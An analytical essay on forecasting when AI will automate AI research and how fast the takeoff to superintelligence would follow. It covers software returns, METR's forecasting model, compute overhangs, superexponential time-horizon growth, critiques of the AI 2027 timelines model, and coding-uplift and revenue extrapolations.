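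Two forecasters can therefore agree on r and still expect takeoffs of different lengths. With r at 1.25, software becomes infinite after 7.7 times the length of its first doubling if λ is 1, and after about 15 times that length if λ is 0.5. Davidson ranks the penalty for parallel work third among the inputs that matter most for takeoff speed, just ahead of software returns.

Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about 17 months of full automation. They start with software doubling every 4.5 months and average Ho and Whitfill's estimates from papers, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic, but they hope the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone. The 17-month figure depends on λ as well as the ratio.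 If we keep the ratio and set λ to 1, the tenfold increase takes 23 months, and with λ at 0.5 it takes 44 months.

Automated researchers may duplicate less work than people do, because they can share everything they learn and copies can start from the same knowledge. They can also think faster, which helps with work that must be done in sequence. Still, as Ho and Whitfill point out, even an unlimited number of copies of a brilliant researcher couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes.

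Training adds another delay, since the largest runs can take three months or more. A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's calculation, if the first run after full automation takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. But gains used this way don't make models more capable, so progress accelerates less. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the time from full automation of AI research to strongly superhuman AI between one and three times as long.

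### Tasks that AI can't do yet

If AI has automated a share f of research tasks and does them almost instantly, researchers can concentrate on the rest, and each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human effort. When research can go only as fast as people finish those tasks, it speeds up by the same factor. Automating half of the tasks doubles the speed, automating 90% makes research ten times faster, and automating 99% makes it 100 times faster.

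Davidson treats this as a minimum, because plentiful AI work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce human work on others. His best guess for the size of this effect gives a maximum speed-up of 1/(1 − f)³. Automating half of the tasks then makes research between two and eight times faster, depending on how much AI labour is available. The value a forecaster chooses within this range affects both the arrival date and takeoff, because it changes how much AI helps before and during the gap.

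Unlike a high r, AI's ability to make up for scarce human work can matter well before full automation. At 20% automation, this ability could raise the speed-up from 1.25 times to nearly two times. At 90%, it could raise the speed-up from ten times to as much as 1,000 times, so it still affects takeoff much more than it affects when advanced AI arrives.

Both formulas assume that researchers can move at once to whatever AI can't do. A career programmer may not be much help in choosing research directions, and this mismatch would delay full automation. Chan and colleagues say there is little data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would slow the rest. They cite theoretical work showing that progress could still become explosive if AI keeps automating more tasks in both software and hardware research quickly enough.

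### METR's eight-input model

The simpler forecasting model that METR published in February 2026 combines most of these limits. Its first equation is a version of the growth law:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of AI research that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. AI's own labour doesn't appear, because the model assumes that people working on the remaining tasks always set the pace. The second equation determines f:

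ln(f / (1 − f)) = (ln(CS) − ln E) / w

CS is effective compute, and E is the amount of effective compute at which AI can do half of the research. The input w measures how slowly automation responds to better AI. Effective compute must grow by a factor of e^w, where e is about 2.72, to raise automation from 50% to 73%. Automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, so METR forecasts the date of 99% automation.

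METR assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and that AI could already do 25% to 50% of the research. It draws the uncertain inputs from ranges it calls educated guesses, including 0.3 to 1 for β and 1.5 to 4.2 for w. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher in most runs.

None of these runs involves self-sustaining acceleration. When AI is close to automating everything, doubling software efficiency multiplies research output by 2^(α/w). Acceleration on fixed staff and chips would require α/w to exceed β. Even with the most favourable values in METR's ranges, α/w is about 0.23, still below β at 0.3. Growth in staff and computing power keeps progress going, so a forecast of 99% automation in the early 2030s doesn't depend on r being above 1.

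The two inputs that affect METR's date most are β and w. β can matter early, despite the earlier result that r matters little until automation is substantial. METR fixes the starting pace of software progress but sets the growth of staff and compute separately from β, so that pace needn't last. With mid-range weights, staff and compute alone would keep software growing fivefold a year only if β were about 0.5. If β were 1, growth would fall towards a little over twofold a year, and if it were 0.3, growth would rise towards 15-fold. The 99% milestone also comes after a long period of heavy automation, when we expect r to matter more.

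METR intends the model to forecast arrival, and the model leaves out improvements in AI's research judgement that could make takeoff faster. The time from 50% to 99% automation still gives a rough takeoff duration. The table assumes that AI could do 37.5% of the research in January 2026. To isolate the effect of w, it also assumes that effective compute keeps growing at METR's initial rate, about 13-fold a year.

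| w | Years from January 2026 to 99% automation | Years from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 2.85 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 4.2 | 8.4 | 7.5 |

A lower w makes 99% automation arrive earlier and shortens takeoff. A lower β does the same by speeding up software progress throughout. AI's share of research in January 2026 changes the arrival date but, at a constant speed, doesn't affect the time from 50% to 99%.

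A lower w also narrows the gap between partial and nearly full automation. METR's model fixes how much AI can already do, so a narrower gap goes with an earlier arrival. In Davidson's model, which fixes the compute needed for full automation, it goes with a later one.

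## Growth in computing power and the stock already built

In METR's model, growth in staff and computing power sustains progress until automation reaches 99%. Faster growth in computing power can bring automation forward and shorten takeoff. But chips also accumulate, so the later AI takes over research, the more computing power it can use from the start. This can make a later takeoff faster.

Suppose the world's AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year until 2030 and 1.3-fold a year after that. If AI takes over research in 2038 instead of 2028, it starts with about 41 times as much computing power, but that stock is growing by only 30% a year instead of 125%. The later takeoff is faster only if the larger stock outweighs the slower growth.

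### Why faster growth shortens both

Developers use chips both to train models and to run the experiments that improve software. If research input grows at the same rate as computing power, software settles at r times that rate, so:

g(effective compute) = (1 + r) × g(computing power)

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) similarly finds that if growth in computing power halves, so does growth in the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The paper assumes that experiments drive software progress and that software can't improve itself without more chips, so the result applies to the years before AI does most of the research.

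When growth in research input slows, software growth slows gradually. If research input had been growing 2.25-fold a year and its growth rate suddenly halved, about 70% of the resulting slowdown in software growth would occur within two years, assuming r is 1.25.

If progress slows on a particular date, the speed of takeoff also depends on when takeoff starts. The table uses the toy model with a gap of four orders of magnitude, but halves the speed of progress after year five.

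| Distance to full automation (L) | Year takeoff starts | Takeoff duration in years | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 10.2 |

If progress moves at a constant speed, a longer distance to full automation delays it without changing how long takeoff lasts. If progress slows over time, anything that delays the start of takeoff pushes more of it into the slow period. The same thing happens in the AI Futures Model, where making the Automated Coder harder to reach lengthens takeoff mainly because computing power is growing more slowly by then.

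### Growth and its limits in 2026

The AI Futures Model takes its projections of the leading company's computing power and staff as given, and divides the chips in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. The projections assume that growth will slow, which delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about a year compared with the AI 2027 forecasts. By August 2026 the projections were eight months old, and Halstead had since raised his expectations for how much companies would spend on AI.

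The earlier *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027 projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching the equivalent of 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by December 2027. It also projected that the leading company would use about 35% of its computing power for experiments and only 5–10% to run AI systems that do research.

The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since the Colossus 1 data centre opened in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. That is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI also found that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to two million H100-equivalents. The number of chips shipped rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips.

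If the world's stock of computing power grows 2.25-fold a year and the largest site's computing power grows 3.3-fold, the largest site's share of the total rises by almost half each year. That share can't exceed 100%, so growth at the largest sites must eventually slow towards the world's rate, even if chip factories keep expanding as fast as before.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judged that investment and power supplies could probably support existing trends until 2030. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains why growth could slow even if investors remain willing to pay. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to a cluster. Larger expansions need new data centres, power supplies and eventually chip factories, which take much longer to build. Companies must therefore commit more money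 earlier, before they know whether the next generation of AI will justify it.

AI companies also need chips to serve customers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. The shortage gives companies a reason to build more capacity, but until they do, serving more customers leaves fewer chips for research.

In the podcast interview AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland says growth in both chips and research staff will slow a lot in the 2030s. He said his dates would be significantly earlier if both kept growing at the same rate. At the time, his median date for the Automated Coder was around 2032, with roughly a one-in-four chance that it would arrive after the late 2030s. The slowdown would matter much less if AI took over research before 2030.

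### The case for a faster takeoff after a long wait

Kokotajlo suspected that late takeoffs might be extremely fast, contrary to the December 2025 version of his model. He reasoned that vast computing power would have accumulated by then, and that the first methods to reach the important milestones would use it inefficiently.

A company's human research staff can't grow nearly as fast as its stock of chips. If the company has 41 times as many chips when AI takes over research, and each AI researcher needs the same computing power, it can run 41 times as many AI researchers. Because the company already has the chips, slow growth in chip production wouldn't delay this jump.

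Inefficient methods would also leave those researchers plenty to improve. On Cotra's central estimate, the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or roughly 10^24 in 30 years. Training the first AGI with 10^31 physical operations would take ten million times as much computation as a person uses in growing up and learning a profession. This comparison exaggerates how much computation could be saved, since evolution did some of the brain's training in advance. Even so, the more computation it takes to train the first AGI, the more room there probably is to reduce that amount.

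The argument is strongest if AGI depends on one missing idea. Companies could spend many years building data centres without getting much closer to AGI. Once someone found the idea, they could apply it at full scale in those data centres almost immediately.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave accumulated computing power as a reason to reach AGI soon. He wrote that shorter timelines were more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang", meaning less computing power already in existence when developers learn how to build AGI with it. By takeoff he meant the time between the first AGI and its more powerful successors, which he hoped would be long enough for people to solve safety problems and adapt.

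On the forum LessWrong, readers of Altman's statement disagreed about what he meant. One objected that if AGI came very soon, developers would still be able to use much more computing power, so the overhang would be large. Davidson similarly argues that an early takeoff leaves more room to raise the largest training run's share of the world's chips. Another reader thought Altman was imagining a ten-year delay in AGI research, after which AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader replied that ten years of research and a ten-year halt followed by quick success would both count as "10 year timelines" but would leave AI software in very different states.

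### Using spare chips to reach automation sooner

Accumulated chips can also make full automation arrive sooner, because developers can run a less capable AI for longer on each problem instead of training a larger one. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to each maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

In Davidson's central case, developers with enough computing power to perform the 10^36 operations needed to train AGI can run about 10 trillion copies of it, far more than they need. He also considers an earlier point, when they can perform a training run of 10^34 operations and their computing power would be enough to run 100 billion copies of the full AGI. If they gave the weaker AI 100 times as much computation to think with, it might do as much work as one billion AGIs. Allowing for this tradeoff makes his best-guess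 date for full automation about five years earlier.

The trade weakens the argument for a fast late takeoff because it shortens the wait for advanced AI and uses up much of the stock of computing power. In Davidson's example, developers start with the equivalent of one billion AI workers instead of 10 trillion. That is still an enormous research staff, but it is 10,000 times smaller than if they had waited.

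The effect on takeoff of trading extra thinking time for less training depends on which milestones the trade makes easier to reach. In the original toy model, if the trade lowers the training requirement for both 20% and full automation by two orders of magnitude, full automation comes two years sooner and the length of takeoff doesn't change. If it helps only with full automation, perhaps because chips are scarcer when AI reaches 20%, full automation comes 0.8 years sooner and takeoff is 0.8 years shorter.

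### What a larger stock does for research

If research continues during a long wait for advanced AI, human researchers use the chips for experiments and find the easier improvements, so further progress takes more effort. The rate of software growth then depends mainly on how quickly research input is growing, and a large stock of chips doesn't by itself raise it.

Automation changes this by suddenly increasing the number of researchers. To compare takeoffs in 2028 and 2038, suppose human-led software progress has slowed in proportion to growth in computing power. If the later company has k times as many chips, its pace of software progress just after automation, relative to the earlier company's, is:

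(later growth in chips / earlier growth in chips) × k^w

Here w measures how much extra AI researchers help when the number of experiments doesn't rise with them. In the opening example, k is 41 and the number of chips is growing at about a third of its earlier rate.

| Value of w | Gain from the larger stock | Starting pace of the later takeoff relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
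| 1/6 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 1/3 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 2/3 | 12 | 3.9 |

With Ho and Whitfill's weights, w is one third and the two effects almost cancel. Allowing for duplicated work could halve w and make the later takeoff start more slowly. The AI Futures Model applies a penalty of about this size to coding, where 100 times as much labour counts as roughly ten times as much. If researchers can achieve almost nothing without more large experiments, w is close to zero and the larger stock hardly helps.

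If software research stops while companies keep building chips, improvements are no harder to find when it resumes, and researchers have more AI colleagues and more computing power for experiments. With 41 times as many chips, research could go up to 41 times faster than it would have without the delay. But if every useful experiment has to grow with the largest training run, the number of experiments stays the same and research goes only about 3.5 times faster.

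Altman's argument is therefore much stronger for a halt in research than for a long period of ordinary progress. A ban on large training runs would fall in between, because researchers could continue with smaller experiments. If the world's stock of chips kept growing 2.25-fold a year, developers would have about 11 times as many chips after a three-year ban. Limiting chip production as well would prevent most of that build-up.

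Software returns, r, determine how long the initial burst lasts if AI makes both research labour and experiments more productive in proportion to software efficiency. If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating, so a larger stock that speeds up the first doubling also shortens the whole takeoff. If r is below 1, the burst fades and software growth settles at r / (1 − r) times growth in computing power. With r at 0.5, the two grow at the same rate. Effective compute then grows by about 0.70 orders of magnitude a year if computing power is still growing 2.25-fold a year, but by only 0.23 if that has slowed to 1.3-fold. Another two orders of magnitude would take just under three years in the first case and almost nine in the second.

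A late takeoff can still be fast with weak software returns if the burst is large enough to carry AI to the second milestone. Otherwise, the company has to wait for new chips, which helps explain why late arrivals tend to have slower takeoffs in the AI Futures Model. In the version that Kokotajlo doubted, improvements in AI's research judgement alone led to accelerating progress in only 38% of runs. Many of the other runs still reached superintelligence but relied more on the growing supply of chips.

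The project's earlier takeoff model held computing power fixed, so it left out both this reason for late takeoffs to be slow and the accumulated stock that might make them fast. With no new chips to sustain a slowing takeoff, it also gave more probability to both very fast and very slow takeoffs than the current model does.

### If AI also designs and makes the chips

The feedback loop in the AI Futures Model leaves out chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In Davidson's simulations, which include them, hardware improves much faster as full automation approaches.

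| Years before full automation | Median time for FLOP per dollar to double, in years |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 |

Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has led to about five doublings in FLOP per dollar, so AI researchers could improve hardware a lot, though the supply of physical equipment would limit them. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment could make hardware research about 100 times faster. Companies would still have to manufacture the new designs.

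Because factories take time to respond, automated chipmaking should shorten slow takeoffs more than fast ones. Partly for this reason, Lifland adjusted his December 2025 forecast, raising the probability of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, but within one year only from 26% to 30%. Halstead thinks that including hardware automation would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, so he put random upper limits on takeoff length in his forecast.

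In the AI Futures Model, slow takeoffs tend to come late, so shortening them would weaken the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. If automated chipmaking meant that every takeoff lasted at most two years, the durations in the table with the year-five slowdown would be 1.6, 2.0 and 2.0 years instead of 1.6, 2.2 and 3.2.

If AI can restore rapid growth in chip production, the link could even reverse among takeoffs that last several years, because an early takeoff would lose much of its advantage while a late one would still start with more chips. A takeoff that finishes within a few months would be over before new factories could make much difference.

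Automated chipmaking could also prevent some of the late arrivals. AI might be able to help design chips and run factories years before it can do all AI research, which would soften the slowdown expected in the 2030s. Full automation would then come sooner, especially in runs where slow growth in computing power would otherwise have delayed it most.

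## Capability growth that is faster than exponential

Slower growth in computing power delays advanced AI less if each improvement is easier to make than the last. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses OpenAI's projection of its own computing power and finds that AI could reach a one-month time horizon, at 80% reliability, seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. The paper assumes that every doubling of the horizon is equally hard. The AI Futures Project thinks later doublings will be easier, and its forecast arrival dates depend heavily on how much easier.

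A quantity grows exponentially if it doubles at regular intervals, and superexponentially if those intervals get shorter. AI forecasters use "superexponential" for three claims that are easy to confuse.

### Three claims that share a word

- **Research feedback:** AI speeds up AI research, so effective compute grows faster and faster in calendar time.
- **Easier doublings:** each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last, whether or not AI helps with research.
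- **Software singularity:** once AI does all the research, software efficiency doubles at ever shorter intervals on a fixed stock of chips. This is the case where software returns, r, are above 1.

Research feedback affects both forecasts, though it usually does more to shorten takeoff than to bring early milestones forward. Easier doublings mainly affect when the Automated Coder arrives. A software singularity can shorten takeoff to superintelligence, but it can't make the Automated Coder arrive sooner because it affects only what happens after AI takes over research.

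Any of these can be true without the others. METR's eight-input model includes research feedback but deliberately excludes easier doublings, and its median date for 99% automation of AI research is still in 2032. In the AI 2027 timelines model, even the runs labelled "exponential" accelerated, because AI's help with research made effective compute grow faster. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects easier doublings for time horizons but not for every measure of ability. His best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by the same amount for each order of magnitude of effective compute.

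### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

Suppose effective compute grows at a steady pace, so that a doubling which needs 10% less of it also takes 10% less time. Write t₁ for the length of the first doubling and d for the length of each doubling relative to the one before. The first n doublings take:

t₁ + t₁d + t₁d² + … + t₁dⁿ⁻¹ = t₁(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the total time approaches t₁ / (1 − d). If d is 0.9, infinitely many doublings take ten times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes four months, the time horizon reaches infinity in 40 months.

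A forecaster needs only a horizon long enough for an Automated Coder, not an infinite one. The table starts from an invented horizon of one hour and a first doubling that takes four months. Reaching one working year (2,000 hours) takes about 11 doublings, and 125 working years takes about 18.

| d | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a 125-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
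| 1 | 44 | 72 | never |
| 0.95 | 34 | 48 | 80 |
| 0.92 | 30 | 39 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 34 | 40 |

Raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years adds 28 months to the forecast if every doubling takes the same time, but only seven months if d is 0.9. A low d therefore makes the forecast less sensitive to the required horizon, which helps because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was one year and Lifland's was 125 years.

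Lifland tried both values in the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's other settings and a current doubling time of 4.5 months. The higher requirement moved the Automated Coder from October 2028 to December 2029, a delay of 14 months. At a constant 4.5 months each, the seven extra doublings would have taken 31 months. (Research feedback also shortens the delay in the model, so easier doublings don't explain all of the difference.)

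### Why doublings might get easier

The main argument relies on METR measuring a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI's horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops below 80%. If an AI is far better than people at tasks of every length, there may be no such length, which would make its horizon infinite. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to reach infinity at that amount. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so at some point each doubling of the horizon must get easier.

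The computational physicist titotal, who published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model in June 2025, found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable. Taken literally, it seems to mean that an AI can do a task that would take a person forever. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the AI Futures Project replies that this reading treats the horizon as a measure of a task's intrinsic difficulty. Under the project's definition, an AI with an infinite horizon might still fail at many tasks. It only has to succeed at the tasks people can do, about as quickly and cheaply as they would.

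That answers the objection about tasks without end, but an AI that beat people at tasks of every length could still have a finite horizon. People often fail at long tasks, so the AI could outperform them and still succeed less than 80% of the time on projects that take decades.

Lifland responds with a thought experiment about human coders who work 100 times faster than normal. In the time allowed for a task, such a coder could try it 100 times. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the coder can tell when one has worked, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This assumes the attempts fail independently, which seems doubtful for long projects, where the same misunderstanding could ruin every attempt. Lifland thinks an infinite horizon is substantially more likely for superintelligent AI, but he doesn't rule out a finite one.

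Even if the horizon does become infinite, we can't infer from that when the doublings start to get easier. The horizon could double at a steady rate until it reached a century and only then grow faster than exponentially. That speed-up would come too late to affect the arrival of an Automated Coder that needs a horizon of one year.

The AI Futures Project's second argument is about the skills that tasks of different lengths require. An AI mostly needs more specialised knowledge to go from one-minute to two-minute tasks, but to go from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks it mostly needs to get better at planning, breaking work into parts and noticing its own mistakes. These skills are much the same across long projects, so improving them should help with many long tasks at once.

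titotal is sceptical that this holds for today's kind of AI, which learns from huge numbers of examples. Short tasks have far more examples and tutorials than long ones. An amateur might get through a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, while a one-year job calls for someone with years of experience.

titotal also worked out what the curve implies at long horizons. With AI 2027's median settings, the horizon would go from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks of ordinary research. Developers would have hardly any more chips, data or staff at the end of the five weeks than at the beginning, so it is hard to see what would make the AI so much more reliable.

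This matters more when the required horizon is longer. A forecaster who requires 125 years relies heavily on the steepest part of the curve, which a forecaster who thinks one year is enough never uses. In the bottom row of the table, the eighteenth doubling takes only about 20 days.

### What the critique changed

Titotal also questioned the curve's fit to the evidence, and fitted two different curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months then. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the past. Its case for easier doublings rests on the conceptual arguments, which don't determine the value of d.

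titotal also pointed out that the date of the infinite horizon depends only on t₁ and d. Someone could lower the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and the model would still reach infinity on the same day.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that a user who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. We can apply this to the extreme example, where the horizon starts at 15 nanoseconds and takes about 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes. If d is 0.9 and the doubling that starts at 15 minutes takes four months, the first doubling takes about 14 years, and the horizon reaches infinity after about 145 years instead of 40 months.

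This is a good defence of the curve, but it means that the starting horizon and the doubling time aren't separate inputs. A user who changes only one of them is assuming a different theory of how AI improves.

The most consequential mistake was in the research feedback. titotal ran the model backwards and found that AI would have made research slower in 2022 than it would have been with no AI at all. Lifland had meant the code to raise the benefit of AI smoothly from a 1.1-fold speed-up to an 8.5-fold one. It applied the smooth growth to the whole multiplier when it should have applied it only to the part above 1:

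- The code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, so AI made research 3.06 times as fast at the halfway point.
- The corrected version takes the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5 and then adds 1, which gives 1.87.

Correcting this error moved the median by about nine months. The project also made changes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few small ones of its own. Together, the correction and these changes moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

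The project retreated less from the assumption that each doubling is easier than the last. The original model gave this a 45% chance, with d at 0.9, and the project now thinks the chance should have been higher. For the AI Futures Model, Lifland chose a median d of 0.92. He had estimated how hard successive doublings would be before looking at what his answers implied. These estimates suggested that doublings start getting substantially easier at horizons of weeks to months, so a constant d makes early doublings too easy relative to late ones. He kept d constant because he couldn't find a better function that was equally simple.

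### Whether the recent speed-up is evidence

Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but more quickly towards the end. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that METR's revised data show tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months, compared with 3.3-fold growth a year in the original estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes an even faster rise, from a horizon of about five hours at 50% reliability for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

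Doubling times could be getting shorter because doublings get easier, or because AI companies switched once to a faster but steady pace. A few years of data can't easily separate the two explanations. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the speed-up to rapid growth in reinforcement learning, and predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Kokotajlo leaned towards the same explanation in December 2025, because AI was also improving faster on other tests, for which there is no argument that doublings should get easier.

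The newest measurements are also the least certain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) calls the measurement behind the jump in early 2026 unreliable. It also describes AI completing software projects that would take people months or years, provided the results are easy to check. AI's horizon on those projects is evidently far longer than 12 hours, so the measured horizon depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose.

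In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project responded to the new data mainly by cutting its estimate of t₁, the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. This was one of several reasons Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

### From 2028 to 2049

When METR changed only d, the dates for the Automated Coder ranged from 2028 to 2049. That is a much wider range than in the table above, where 18 doublings take 34 to 72 months, because the table assumes that effective compute grows steadily. In the AI Futures Model, growth in chips and staff slows, so if doublings don't get easier, many fall in the 2030s, when each takes longer than it would today.

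The effect is smaller when the horizon is already growing quickly. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, making every doubling equally hard delayed the Automated Coder by about five years, to 2034. If he also assumed that the horizon was doubling about every four months, the Automated Coder arrived in 2030, because more of the doublings happened before the slowdown.

METR's note argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate d precisely. It suggests that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range of dates much more.

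### Why takeoff depends on it less

After the Automated Coder arrives, the time horizon keeps growing but no longer directly affects the AI Futures Model's results. The results then depend on how quickly AI's research taste improves, how useful further automation of coding is, and how many chips the company has.

The model uses a separate input to set an Automated Coder's research taste. If easier doublings bring the Automated Coder forward by three years, it still arrives with the same taste and needs the same amount of further improvement. In this respect, d acts like L in the toy model, which changes the date of takeoff but not its length.

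A lower d still affects takeoff indirectly, because it lets takeoff start before growth in computing power slows. The AI Futures Project also assigns a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly its research taste improves.

A user who lowers d and changes nothing else will see only the benefit of the earlier start. Selecting the runs in which the Automated Coder came early will show a larger change in takeoff, because those runs also tend to have fast-improving research taste. An argument that convinced us of easier doublings would change our takeoff forecast by that larger amount only if it also gave us reason to expect better taste. The argument about planning skills might, since people use the same skills to run a research programme, but the argument from infinite horizons doesn't, because it follows from a definition.

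### Forecasting from coding uplift

Of the two alternatives to time horizons that the AI Futures Project added in August 2026, it gives more weight to coding uplift.

An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't make engineers any faster, so the project extrapolates the amount above 1. Going from 1.1 to 1.2 counts as a doubling, and so does going from 2 to 3. If U₀ is today's uplift, τ is the doubling time of the amount above 1, and U_AC is the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder, the wait is:

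wait = τ × log₂[(U_AC − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The amount of uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months until the Automated Coder |
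|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Automated Coder level of 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |
| Current uplift of 4 instead of 2 | 13 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | 44 |

The required level of uplift matters much less than the required time horizon. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full AI Futures Model, adds only 0.7 doublings, whereas Kokotajlo's and Lifland's required horizons were seven doublings apart. The project expects uplift to accelerate somewhat too, but this makes less difference because so few doublings are left.

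Current uplift is the weak point because estimates of it vary widely. The table's figure of 4 comes from an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, in which employees' answers averaged a fourfold speed-up. The figure of 1.04 comes from a METR study that found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

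The doubling time comes largely from surveys too. Anthropic employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because one of the models in use, Claude Mythos, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

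People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If employees always report twice the true amount above 1, the estimated doubling time is still correct and only the starting point is wrong, which makes the forecast five months too early at Kokotajlo's doubling time. The error would be larger if employees' exaggeration had grown as AI became more impressive, because the estimated doubling time would then also be too short.

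In the full model, the user sets today's uplift and how fast it is growing. The model then calculates the effective compute at which AI could do all the coding, and from that the date when this level is reached. The three-number formula leaves out growth in chips, staff and AI's help with research, all of which can change that date.

### Forecasting from revenue

The other new method extrapolates the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses a company's annual revenue when it first has an Automated Coder, and the model calculates when AI will be capable enough to generate that revenue.

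Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it is less closely tied to coding ability. A company can earn more by using a larger share of its chips to serve customers, or by raising its profit margins, without its AI getting better at writing code. The project allows for this by assuming that revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold.

The required revenue is also a guess. If revenue kept growing five- to sevenfold a year, a requirement ten times higher would delay the Automated Coder by 14 to 17 months.

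### How much the agreement is worth

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date for the Automated Coder from time horizons, uplift and revenue. He had chosen the inputs without calculating the results first, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

The agreement does weaken one objection to his forecast. Someone who rejects infinite horizons or thinks d should be 1 can no longer dismiss an Automated Coder in 2028 on those grounds alone, because neither uplift nor revenue depends on infinite horizons or the value of d.

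It is weaker evidence about the date itself. One person chose the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. The methods also use the same projections of chips and staff, and the same equations for how research improves software. If chip supplies fall short or AI helps with research less than assumed, all three dates will be too early.

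They also extrapolate from many of the same AI systems. A run of unusually good models in early 2026 would have raised time horizons, uplift and revenue at once, making a temporary burst of progress look like a lasting trend on every measure.

All three methods stop at the Automated Coder, so their agreement provides little evidence about how long takeoff will last. That depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves, which Lifland calls "by far the most important parameter for takeoff" in the AI Futures Project's model.

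## Research taste as a shared input in the AI Futures Model

Research taste matters most after AI takes over coding, but it starts to affect the pace of research before then. Its effect on each forecast depends on where it enters the AI Futures Model's calculation.

### From effective compute to faster research

At every moment of a simulated run, the model calculates how fast software is improving. The default values below come from the version published in December 2025. The example assumes that AI can do 90% of coding tasks and has practically unlimited capacity for them, while the company's supply of chips for experiments stays the same.

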